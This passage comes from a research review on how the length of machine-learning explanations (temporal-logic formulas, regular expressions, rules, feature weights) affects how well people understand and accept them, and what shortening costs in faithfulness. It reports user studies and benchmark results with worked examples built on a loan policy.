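| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than chance, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another. Fifty-five people took part, and the main analysis excluded four who thought aloud and eight who gave up. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points.

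These specifications were longer than the earlier ones, with 43 to 97 symbols and a depth of 3 to 5, yet size again had no significant effect. Validity had no significant effect either, so the tendency to approve invalid specifications did not clearly recur. Accuracy is not comparable between the two experiments because the games and the number of possible answers differed.

The routes participants supplied may explain why examples helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have supplied routes that satisfied it. A participant could find three winning routes that satisfied the specification and still miss one that loses. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a better way to check a guarantee, because a single losing route refutes it.

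### Misreading short temporal formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied formulas much shorter than these. They used a first round with 90 students to develop the questions, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had already seen LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The two groups of students got 23% and 24% of the answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English sentences into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for both groups of students and 28% for the researchers.

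"Until" caused many of the errors. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 in the later group, thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened. Others thought that p had to stop when q began. Another common mistake was reading an "always" into a formula that lacked one. "Red implies next next next red" means only that if the light is red at the first step, it will be red three steps later. Several people, including four of the researchers, took it to apply whenever the light was red.

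These mistakes are a problem for methods that minimise size. Such a method would shorten "(p until q) and eventually q" to "p until q", which means the same. But the removed part states explicitly that q must happen, which many readers miss. The longer version might well be easier to read correctly, though Greenman and colleagues did not compare the two. Similarly, a program that looks for the smallest formula separating good runs from bad ones will leave out "always" if the examples can be separated without it, and some readers will then assume it is there.

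Even specialists make mistakes with short formulas. Greenman and colleagues describe "(always red) until not red", a common wrong answer in their study, as impossible to satisfy, but it is true whenever the red light is off at the first step. In that case, there is no earlier step at which "always red" must hold.

In the 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues found that students new to LTL described 39% to 48% of formulas incorrectly. People at a research symposium on temporal logic and their colleagues got 20% of descriptions and 34% of written formulas wrong, although some were short of time. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote "eventually (red and next always not red)". This formula requires that there is a last time red is on, but allows red to have been on before. A correct formula is "not red until (red and next always not red)", which has nine symbols instead of seven.

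More recent data look similar. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report that about 254 users of an online tutor answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was again to assume an "always" that was not there. Automatically translating formulas into English does not reliably solve the problem. The tutor translated the five-symbol formula "eventually (n implies always z)" as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues acknowledge is confusing.

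In these studies, people with some training often misread temporal formulas of fewer than ten symbols. None of the studies systematically varied length, so they don't show whether short formulas are easier than long ones.

Naming a common temporal property seems to make it easier to understand. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compares LTL with a catalogue of named patterns and a language for querying streams of events, in two experiments with 216 participants in total. A pattern might express "always (p implies eventually q)" as "q responds to p". People understood the patterns best, the event language second and LTL worst, even though the event language can spread one property over several queries. In a separate experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote specifications, and those who used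 the patterns were more often correct. The patterns work much like cognitive chunks with familiar names, but the languages also differ in vocabulary and structure, so these results do not isolate the effect of length.

People may also be able to choose the right formula without reading any. In their 2026 work, Prasad and colleagues had people with almost no knowledge of LTL classify example runs as acceptable or not, while a program eliminated candidate formulas inconsistent with their answers. The median number of classifications was 8 with three candidates and 13 with nine. The effort comes from telling the candidates apart, so it need not increase with formula length.

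### Equivalent regular expressions

Chapman, Wang and Stolee (2017), in *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, compared regexes that match the same strings but are written differently. They recruited 180 people online, most with programming experience, and tested 60 regexes on 30 people each. For each regex, participants decided which of five strings it matched and then wrote a matching string of their own. The regexes formed 42 pairs, but Chapman and colleagues dropped one pair because its two regexes turned out not to be equivalent.

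The shorter of two equivalent regular expressions was not always easier to understand. People often understood `[0-9]` better than `[\d]`, although both match a single digit and the second is one character shorter. The first shows which characters it matches, while a reader has to know what `\d` stands for. But Chapman and colleagues recommend `a+` over the longer `aa*`, based on both comprehension and how often programmers use each form.

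Across all 60 regexes, length did not significantly predict either score at the 5% level, though it came fairly close for deciding which strings matched (p = 0.09). Characters are also a crude unit of regex size. `\072`, a code for a colon, has four characters, the same as `ab*c`, which matches an "a", then any number of "b"s, then a "c".

Unexpectedly, regexes whose smallest automata had more states, up to eight, were easier to understand (p = 0.015 for deciding which strings matched and 0.007 for writing a matching string). Participants saw only the regexes, so this doesn't mean that people prefer large automata. A regex that spells out ordinary text, such as `tri[a-f]3`, is easy to read but needs a new state for almost every character, whereas one that matches a single unusual character needs very few states. This may explain the result, but Chapman and colleagues did not test it. Their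 analysis also estimated 45 effects from only 60 regexes, so the finding needs replication.

When people understood one regex in an equivalent pair better than the other, the difference must have come from how the regexes are written. The size of the smallest automaton cannot explain it, since that automaton is the same for both.

### Reading state machines

Engineers use state machines to understand existing software. These are automata whose transitions can also carry conditions and actions. *Transformation- and Pattern-based State Machine Mining* cites a 2019 study by Said and others showing that state machines extracted from C code help people understand embedded software, the software inside cars and other devices. This supports using state machines as explanations, but comparing people who have an extracted machine with people who don't would not show how large the machine should be.

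Said and Quante (2019), in *Mining of Comprehensible State Machine Models for Embedded Software Comprehension*, assume that machines with a very high number of states and transitions are not useful to people, and their method lets users reduce both. The assumption is reasonable for extreme cases such as the 1,024-state automaton for the lender's second rule, which few people would try to read, but it is not a reason to prefer ten states to twelve.

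Counting states can also understate a machine's complexity, because designers can move complexity into the transitions. *Painting Flowers* (2020) examined 1,500 state machines at a large company that makes embedded systems and found that 25.3% had only one state. Many modelling guidelines advise against such machines because they consider a meaningful machine to have more than one state. A single-state machine is as simple as possible by number of states, but it can have any number of transitions, each with its own conditions.

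None of these studies tested whether the number of states measures how understandable an explanation is. Weiss and colleagues' results also don't show whether people can follow the automata they extracted from neural networks. A direct test would be easy to design. Experimenters could give some readers the lender's three-state automaton and others the equivalent six-state one, then compare how quickly and accurately the two groups predict their automaton's decisions.

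## Studies of which explanations people prefer and accept

People who can apply an explanation correctly may still not accept it. For example, a doctor can follow a one-condition diagnostic rule and still think that nobody should diagnose a patient that way. When experimenters ask people which explanation they find more convincing, they often choose the longer one.

### Long and short rules with equal coverage

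In their experiment on plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning programs to generate 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

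Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people recruited online which of two rules was more plausible, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The rules concerned mushrooms, the quality of living in cities, traffic accidents in different countries and film ratings. The researchers picked these subjects because most people would understand the rules but could not tell from their own knowledge whether they were true.

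They measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. It takes every two judgments and checks whether the one with the larger difference in length also leans further towards the longer rule. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that about 68% of these comparisons fit the pattern and 32% go against it. The last column gives the result for a second group, who first had to show that they understood "and":

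| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | τ after questions on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | not reported |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | not reported |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no detectable difference for the other two topics.

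The largest effect, for mushrooms, is based on the fewest rules. The analysis treats the 250 mushroom judgments as independent, but they concern only ten pairs of rules, so a couple of short rules that happened to look silly could account for much of the result.

Participants also saw dictionary definitions of "plausible" such as "seeming likely to be true" and read the rules as statements about mushrooms or cities, so the question was not quite about explanations. Someone might doubt that anise-scented mushrooms are safe and still accept the smell as the reason a program labelled one edible.

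Preferring the longer rule can be reasonable when the question is which rule is more likely to be true, because adding a condition to a rule without exceptions makes it a weaker claim. If every mushroom that smells of anise is edible, then so is every mushroom that smells of anise and has broad gills, and the second claim could be true even if the first is false. This doesn't settle which of the two mushroom rules above is more likely to be true, because they share no conditions.

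### Misreading "and"

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

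Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, and the description of Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) suggests that readers may similarly prefer a rule that matches their mental picture of a class, even if another rule is better at telling that class from others.

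However, preferring the longer rule is not a fallacy in itself. An extra condition in a rule only limits when the claim applies, whereas the extra detail in a story about Linda is part of the claim.

It could still come from a misreading of "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. A reader who reads the "and" between a rule's conditions this way will think each new condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer.

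To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave the second group qualifying questions in which one of the two rules had contradictory conditions, and participants had to prefer the other rule to pass. The share who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities, so misunderstandings seem to have been common. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but mostly remained for mushrooms. A rough calculation suggests that the change for cities was probably real, while the smaller change for mushrooms could be due to chance.

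The questions may have screened out people who misread "and", and the rest may have learned from them, since they saw the correct answer and the reason for it after responding. Either way, part of the apparent preference for longer rules came from people who had misunderstood them.

### Rules that distinguish and rules that describe

Misreading "and" doesn't seem to explain the mushroom result, but a distinction that the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski drew in 1983 might. A discriminative rule picks out the members of a class quickly, as in "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what the members have in common, as in "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, and has big ears, tusks and a trunk". The first rule is better for spotting elephants, but someone who had never seen one would learn far more from the second.

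Most rule learners look for discriminative rules. Stecher and others found in 2014 that changing how a learner scores candidate conditions produces longer rules that resemble characteristic ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the two approaches on poisonous mushrooms. The standard learner's first rule has one condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The modified learner's first rule has five conditions (a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules intuitively more convincing because the short ones often rely on a single criterion.

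A method that minimises size will remove the conditions that make a rule descriptive. If every animal with a trunk in a dataset is also large and grey, then "trunk" and "trunk and large and grey" select the same animals, and the method returns "trunk".

But a reader of the longer rule who takes all three conditions to be necessary will conclude that a small animal with a trunk is not an elephant. A safer option is to keep the short rule and list the other facts separately. Gamberger and Lavrač did this in 2003, calling the other facts "supporting factors", and medical experts found the rules more plausible with them.

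Longer rules may also seem more plausible because they have more chances to include a condition that readers consider important. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other participants rate how strongly individual conditions or features bore on the outcome. For cities, the rating of a rule's most relevant condition predicted the rule's plausibility (τ = 0.31) about as well as the average rating did (0.29). For mushrooms, the rating of the most relevant feature correlated positively with plausibility (0.27), while the average rating had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11). One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a rule plausible, even if the others seem weak. These correlations don't separate the effect of relevance from that of length, which would require comparing rules of different lengths that share the same most relevant condition.

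In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. Their preferences correlated with the success rate (τ = 0.24) but not significantly with the number of films (τ = −0.08). One short rule, that English-language films get bad ratings, was right for 52% of 995 films. A longer version, limited to films released in 2010, was right for 53% of 55 films. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate. Extra conditions often raise the success rate while reducing the number of cases, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to favour long rules supported by little evidence.

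### What readers already know

The online participants were not experts in any of the four subjects. In *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Igor Kononenko describes a more direct objection to short explanations from experts, the doctors he consulted. Decision-tree programs prune their trees so that the trees will work on new patients, which leaves paths with only a few conditions. These are the most informative conditions, but many doctors felt that the trees described the diagnoses very poorly.

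The doctors rated another kind of explanation, produced by a naive Bayesian classifier, as very good. The classifier treats each fact about a patient as separate evidence, and the explanation listed every fact with its weight for or against the decision. For one patient with a broken hip, the list had 15 entries. Those in favour of a recovery without complications totalled 2.01 bits and those against totalled 1.03. The difference of 0.98 bits nearly doubles the classifier's initial probability. Physicians said they weigh evidence in much the same way. Kononenko (1993), in *Successive Naive Bayesian Classifier*, also reports that experts appeared to prefer such a list to a single if-then rule.

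Neither paper reports how many doctors gave an opinion or how they were asked. Besides differing in length from the trees, the lists also show evidence against the decision and how much each fact matters, so a doctor might have liked a list of the five largest weights just as much. Short trees do have one practical advantage unrelated to reading, because they need fewer tests, which can be expensive or even harm the patient.

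Doctors notice what a short explanation leaves out, but readers who know less may not. Allahyari and Lavesson used a similar difference in knowledge to explain the conflicting answers they got from students in 2011. Larger models did better on labour contracts, which the students were expected to know something about, and smaller ones did better on contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and attributes help when the subject is familiar and get in the way when it is not.

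With only two datasets, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. The mushroom experiment also counts against the idea, because its online participants showed the strongest preference for longer rules, though few of them can have known much about spore prints. A better test would give the same pair of models to people who know the subject and people who don't.

### Explanations with fewer causes

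Psychologists who study causal explanation have often found that people prefer simpler explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would explain both symptoms, while two other diseases would explain one each. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease.

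This could have been a sensible guess about probability, because an alien is less likely to have two rare diseases than one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that explains both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 67% of aliens have both common diseases and 7% have the rare one. The two-disease explanation is then ten times as likely, but over a third of the students who saw these figures still chose the single disease.

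Across all versions, the students behaved as if they had considered the single disease about four times as likely before they saw any figures. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem requiring the same kind of calculation. In a further experiment, people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was. People could overcome the preference for simplicity when the information left no doubt that the complex explanation was more probable.

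Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), asked whether people count all the causes or only those the explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. The insomnia and poor appetite may have arisen independently, or depression may have caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only depression unexplained.

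Across four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. "Depression and insomnia and poor appetite" has one unexplained cause if the depression caused the other two, while "insomnia and poor appetite" has two. Counting all causes would favour the shorter explanation, and so would counting symbols, since it has three symbols and the longer one has five. People can therefore prefer a longer explanation for its simplicity if the extra part explains the rest.

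The preference for simple explanations depends on the case. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study in which 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations under three causal structures. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and under the third structure they preferred the complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations generally start out more probable but often account for the data less well, so neither kind is always better.

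These findings are compatible with a preference for longer rules. An extra disease may not be present, so adding it makes an explanation less probable. The conditions in an explanation of a classifier's decision, however, are usually known facts about the case. If an applicant knows that p, q and r are all true of her, "you got the loan because of p, q and r" assumes nothing more about her than "because of p and q". The experiments on causes therefore give little reason to expect that people will prefer the shortest formula.

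### Completeness and soundness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, measured understanding and acceptance. Their 17 participants listened to songs recommended by a program, which found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The participants received explanations on paper that varied in soundness (how much of the explanation was true of the program) and completeness (how much of the program it covered).

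People's understanding was scored by how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the program. Three of the four highest scorers had been given explanations that were both very sound and very complete. Most people given a medium version scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to work best and the very sound, very complete explanations to overload people. People given sound but incomplete explanations also scored near the bottom, perhaps because the complicated sheets about individual songs took up their attention.

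Acceptance followed a different pattern. People with complete but unsound explanations were the most positive about whether the benefits justified the effort, but they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. For each song, they had seen a decision tree with a single test, the smallest useful size. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. This suspicion was justified, because the real program used many features. Most people with the fullest explanations trusted them highly, which was also justified.

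Readers in this study therefore mostly trusted the explanations that deserved it, and oversimplifying an explanation lost their trust. But the study was qualitative and each version had only four or five readers, so these patterns are only suggestive. Understanding the program also did not make people like its songs more. If anything, those who understood it better were slightly less satisfied with them.

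### Confidence without accuracy

People can also trust longer explanations more than they should. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge whether large language models had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

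UC Irvine (2025), an account released in January 2025 when the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes two problems. The "calibration gap" is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. The "discrimination gap" concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, so wording can make people's trust more accurate rather than simply increase it.

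These explanations were ordinary prose, and a written justification does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. The result may not apply to rules or formulas, where a reader can check each condition. It does show that people can prefer longer explanations because they look thorough.

Acceptance is a poor target when the reader's job is to check the system. Suppose the lender's program relies on an applicant's postcode. An explanation that mentions only income and repayment record would probably satisfy more applicants than an accurate one, so a method that maximised acceptance would produce the inaccurate one. It could also pad a correct explanation with conditions that sound relevant but don't affect the decision. Asking readers to predict the program's decisions on new applicants could reveal either fault, but asking them which explanation they prefer would not.

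Acceptance is a more reasonable target when the candidate explanations are equally faithful and equally well understood, since people can then choose the one they like without losing either quality. It also matters when people would otherwise ignore a system that has proved reliable. Kononenko argues that a physician who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a program will not take it seriously without further explanation. If she finds a three-condition rule insufficient, a longer explanation may persuade her to consider a correct diagnosis, but it would also make a wrong one more persuasive.

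## Measurements of what shortening an explanation costs in faithfulness

A program can shorten almost any explanation if its users accept some errors, which the exact methods described earlier do not allow. Comparing the most faithful explanation of each size then shows how much each cut in length reduces faithfulness.

### The trade-off for one policy

The lender's two-of-three policy is small enough to work out in full. If the formulas use only "and", "or" and "not", and all eight combinations of p, q and r count equally, the best ones do this well:

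| Size of formula | Best agreement with the lender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 6 of 8 | p |
| 5 to 8 | 7 of 8 | p and (q or r) |
| 9 | 8 of 8 | (p and (q or r)) or (q and r) |

Faithfulness rises in steps as formulas get longer. A formula of up to four symbols can contain at most two variables, and when those two differ, the third determines the outcome. The formula is wrong in half of those cases, so "p and q" is no more faithful than "p", although it is three times as long.

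For the lamp with eight switches, accuracy drops in a single large step. Any formula that leaves out a switch is right for exactly half of the settings, because flipping that switch changes the lamp but not the formula's value. The exact formula, written with exclusive-or, has 15 symbols. Dropping one switch shortens it to 13 symbols and lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

The cost also depends on which cases come up. Suppose that only 2% of applicants have a clean payment record (r), while p and q are each true for half of them, and that the three facts are independent. The same formulas then score very differently:

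| Formula | Size | Agreement if all combinations are equally common | Agreement if r is true for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| p or q | 3 | 75% | 51% |
| p and q | 3 | 75% | 99% |
| p and (q or r) | 5 | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| (p and (q or r)) or (q and r) | 9 | 100% | 100% |

"p and q" is now 99% faithful, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how the lender treats people with clean records. It fails only for people with a clean record and exactly one of the other two facts, wrongly implying that the lender refuses them. These people make up 1% of all applicants but half of those with clean records.

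A high faithfulness percentage can also mean very little. In this population the lender refuses 74% of applicants, so always answering "refuse" would be almost as faithful as "p".

### Penalties and limits

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, is one of the best-known methods that trade faithfulness for simplicity. It explains one decision by fitting a simple model, usually a weighted sum of features, to the original model's behaviour on similar cases. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the general form of what LIME and several related methods minimise:

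(1/m) × Σ closeness(zᵢ) × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + penalty(w)

Here z₁ to zₘ are randomly altered versions of the case, f(zᵢ) is the model's output on each, and w·zᵢ is the weighted sum meant to approximate that output. The closeness factor makes errors count more on versions similar to the original case. The penalty rises with the complexity of the explanation, for example with the number of features with non-zero weight.

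A penalty on size and a limit on size can select different explanations. Suppose a program explains the lender's whole policy by minimising the error rate plus a penalty of λ per symbol. When all combinations are equally common, "p" scores 0.25 + λ, the five-symbol formula scores 0.125 + 5λ, and the exact formula scores 9λ. The exact formula wins if λ is below 1/32, and "p" wins if λ is above it. A limit of five symbols would select the five-symbol formula, but under the penalty that formula can only tie with the other two, when λ is exactly 1/32. The result also depends on how common each combination is. With λ at 0.01, the program picks the exact formula when all combinations are equally common, but "p and q" when clean records are rare.

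A limit on an explanation's size is easier to explain to a user than a size penalty weighted by λ, and LIME in practice lets the user choose how many features to keep. Neither method determines how much error is acceptable, so someone has to choose the limit or λ. Experiments with readers are a better basis for that choice than the mathematics.

### Reasons that are right most of the time

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) defines a weaker kind of sufficient reason for models with true-or-false features. A set of the input's values is δ-relevant if fixing those values and randomizing the other features leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. When δ is 1, the set is an ordinary sufficient reason. The paper describes the choice of δ as a "rate-distortion" trade-off, a term from data compression, because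 a larger δ generally requires a larger set.

For the applicant with p and q true and r false, "p and q" guarantees a loan. "p" alone is right 75% of the time, since an applicant with p gets a loan unless q and r are both false. This figure assumes that q and r behave like independent fair coins, as Wäldchen and colleagues do. *Unifying Formal Explanations* allows the remaining features to follow any distribution. If only 2% of applicants have a clean record and nothing else changes, "p" is right just 51% of the time.

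Adding a true fact to a reason can make it less accurate. Among applicants with p and without r, the lender accepts only those who also have q, so "p and not r" is right 50% of the time, compared with 75% for "p". This cannot happen with exact reasons, because a set of values that guarantees the output still guarantees it when more values are added. Because accuracy can fall as values are added, the usual method of dropping values one at a time can stop too early, when removing any single value takes accuracy below the threshold but removing several at once would not.

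In theory, the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the exact one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. A program has to search the possible sets and, for each one, count how many settings of the remaining features keep the output unchanged. Sampling can estimate the count, but the search stays hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. With 1,000 features and α at 0.1, that factor is about 500. Koriche and colleagues cite later work that extends the approximation limit to single decision trees.

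These are worst cases, and Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, found that programs can compute such reasons for ordinary decision trees in seconds. They trained trees on seven standard datasets and looked for the smallest reasons at three thresholds, for up to 500 cases per dataset. The table gives average numbers of features, next to the average number of tests on the tree's own path:

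| Dataset | Tests on the path | Always right | Right at least 95% of the time | Right at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Income | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Image texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Skin disease | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Soybean disease | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Handwriting (letters) | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

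Accepting reasons that are right 90% of the time shortens them by two-thirds for spam, but by half a feature for letters. The letter trees have 26 possible answers, so a random change to the input may be more likely to produce a different one, but Izza and colleagues did not test this. Dropping values one at a time gave nearly the same lengths in about a hundredth of a second. On every dataset, at least 96% of the results contained no smaller reason that would have met the threshold.

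The large saving for spam needs some caution because the probabilities treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, and emails with randomly chosen word frequencies do not resemble the ones people send. A reason that is right for 92% of such inputs might be right much more or less often for real emails.

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchors, which adds conditions to a rule until it estimates from samples that the rule is precise enough. With a target of 95% and the same uniform inputs, its explanations of the spam tree averaged 28 features and were right only 65% of the time. The shortest reasons at the 90% threshold averaged 2.4 features and were right 92% of the time. A longer explanation is therefore not always more faithful. The trade-off between size and faithfulness applies to the best explanation of each size, and comparing a short explanation from one method with a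 long one from another may only show that one method is better.

For neural networks that classify images, a program can instead weaken the guarantee by letting the pixels outside the explanation change only slightly. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), explanations of a network that recognises handwritten digits averaged 88 pixels when the other pixels could change by up to 0.008, and 219 when they could change by up to 0.012. Allowing changes 50% larger therefore made the explanations two and a half times as long, although lengths varied widely between images.

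Sometimes even quoting the whole input does not guarantee the model's output. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that select part of a text, a protein or a molecule. If every input has the same number of features, the whole input is always a sufficient reason for its output. But when inputs vary in length, one input can be part of another that gets a different label. "Great" is a positive review and also part of "not great", so even the whole first text does not guarantee a positive label. Similarly, a payment history with two missed payments is part of a longer history with three, so quoting it cannot guarantee that the number of missed payments is even.

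Weinbauer and colleagues found inputs that were part of another input with a different label in nine of the ten datasets they examined. No classifier that matches the labels in those nine datasets can have a sufficient explanation for every case. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the inputs were part of a differently labelled one, but removing all the conflicts would have required relabelling 82% of the dataset.

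### Five weights for one decision

Koriche and colleagues allow at most k non-zero weights and also require the weighted sum to equal the model's output on the case being explained. Without the second requirement, which LIME does not impose, the weights that fit best on average can fail to reproduce the decision being explained. For example, write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1 for the lender's facts and decisions. If all eight combinations count equally, the weights that fit the policy best are ½ for each fact. For the applicant with p and q true and r false, the weighted sum is ½, but the lender's decision is 1.

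Koriche and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output over randomly altered versions of the case. Relevance error is how far the model's outputs differ from its output on the original case, measured only on altered cases with the same weighted sum as the original. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of those cases where the model's decision differs. A loan applicant may read an explanation as "people like you in these respects get loans", and that reading is reliable only if the relevance error is low.

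Minimising relevance error directly is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so their programs minimise fidelity error instead. This works because relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times fidelity error for explanations that reproduce the original output, where σ controls how closely the altered cases resemble the original. With k at 5 and σ at 1, about 27% of the features change in each altered case and the factor is 4.79. The measured ratio of relevance error to fidelity error never exceeded 1.95.

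Koriche and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten cases from each. With a limit of five weights, the explanation was nearly reliable for the network trained on credit approvals, with a relevance error under 1%, but poor for the one trained on a dataset called Nomao, where the error was about 23%. On the four datasets where they varied the limit from one weight to eight, the error fell steadily as the limit rose.

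LIME's explanations had the same number of weights as the new method's but did not match the original output in any of the 160 cases. LIME's fidelity error was often lower, because it had more freedom to fit the surrounding cases. Its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. For credit approvals, it was 4.3%, against 0.7% for the new method. The ranking of two equally long explanations can therefore depend on which kind of faithfulness one measures.

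Both error measures rely on artificial cases. The programs split an attribute such as income into yes-or-no features, one for each band, and then change features independently, so an altered applicant can have an income in two bands at once. Some of the error may come from such impossible cases.

Koriche and colleagues also justify the limit by citing Miller's paper on memory and experiments by Lage and colleagues. Lage and colleagues detected no effect of length on accuracy, so their experiments don't show that five weights are a better limit than eight.

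### Formulas fitted to data

The credit and tumour formulas in Kuusisto and Janhunen's talk come from *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a program to fit each formula to half of the data, then tested it on the other half. As formulas get longer, errors keep falling on the first half but eventually level off on the second.

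A formula can have a lower error rate on the data used to fit it than on new people. Suppose people with a certain combination of facts are equally likely to repay a loan or default, and the data contain two such people. Half the time their outcomes match, and a formula can fit both. Otherwise it gets one of them wrong, because it must make the same prediction for both. The best-fitting formula therefore averages 25% error on these two people, but no formula can average less than 50% on new people with the same combination.

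Jaakkola and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of j yes-or-no attributes and n cases, the lowest possible error on the data understates the lowest possible error in the population by at most ½ × √(2^j / n) on average. With 1,000 cases, this limit is 0.045 for three attributes and 0.13 for six.

The chosen formulas were short and did fairly well. The table compares them with the lowest error that Jaakkola and colleagues cite from other methods on the same datasets:

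| Dataset | Size of formula | Error on new cases | Lowest error cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 6 | 27% | 24% |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Radar signals | 7 | 14% | 4% |

The radar result probably exaggerates how much error comes from keeping the formula short. Jaakkola and colleagues recorded only whether each numerical reading was above the median, and they expected this to raise the error for formulas of any length.

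The program fitted the formulas to recorded outcomes, such as whether a tumour was benign, and did not compare them with another classifier's outputs, so these errors do not measure how unfaithful the formulas are to a model. A formula and a neural network can both be right about 75% of the time but make their mistakes on different people.

The error rates limit how often two classifiers can disagree, because with yes-or-no answers they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If they had been tested on the same cases, the credit formula and the best rival could disagree on anywhere from 3% to 51% of applicants. For breast cancer, the range would be about 2% to 7%. A short accurate formula must therefore be fairly faithful to any other accurate model when the problem allows very accurate predictions, but accuracy is almost no evidence of faithfulness when nobody can predict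 the outcome well.

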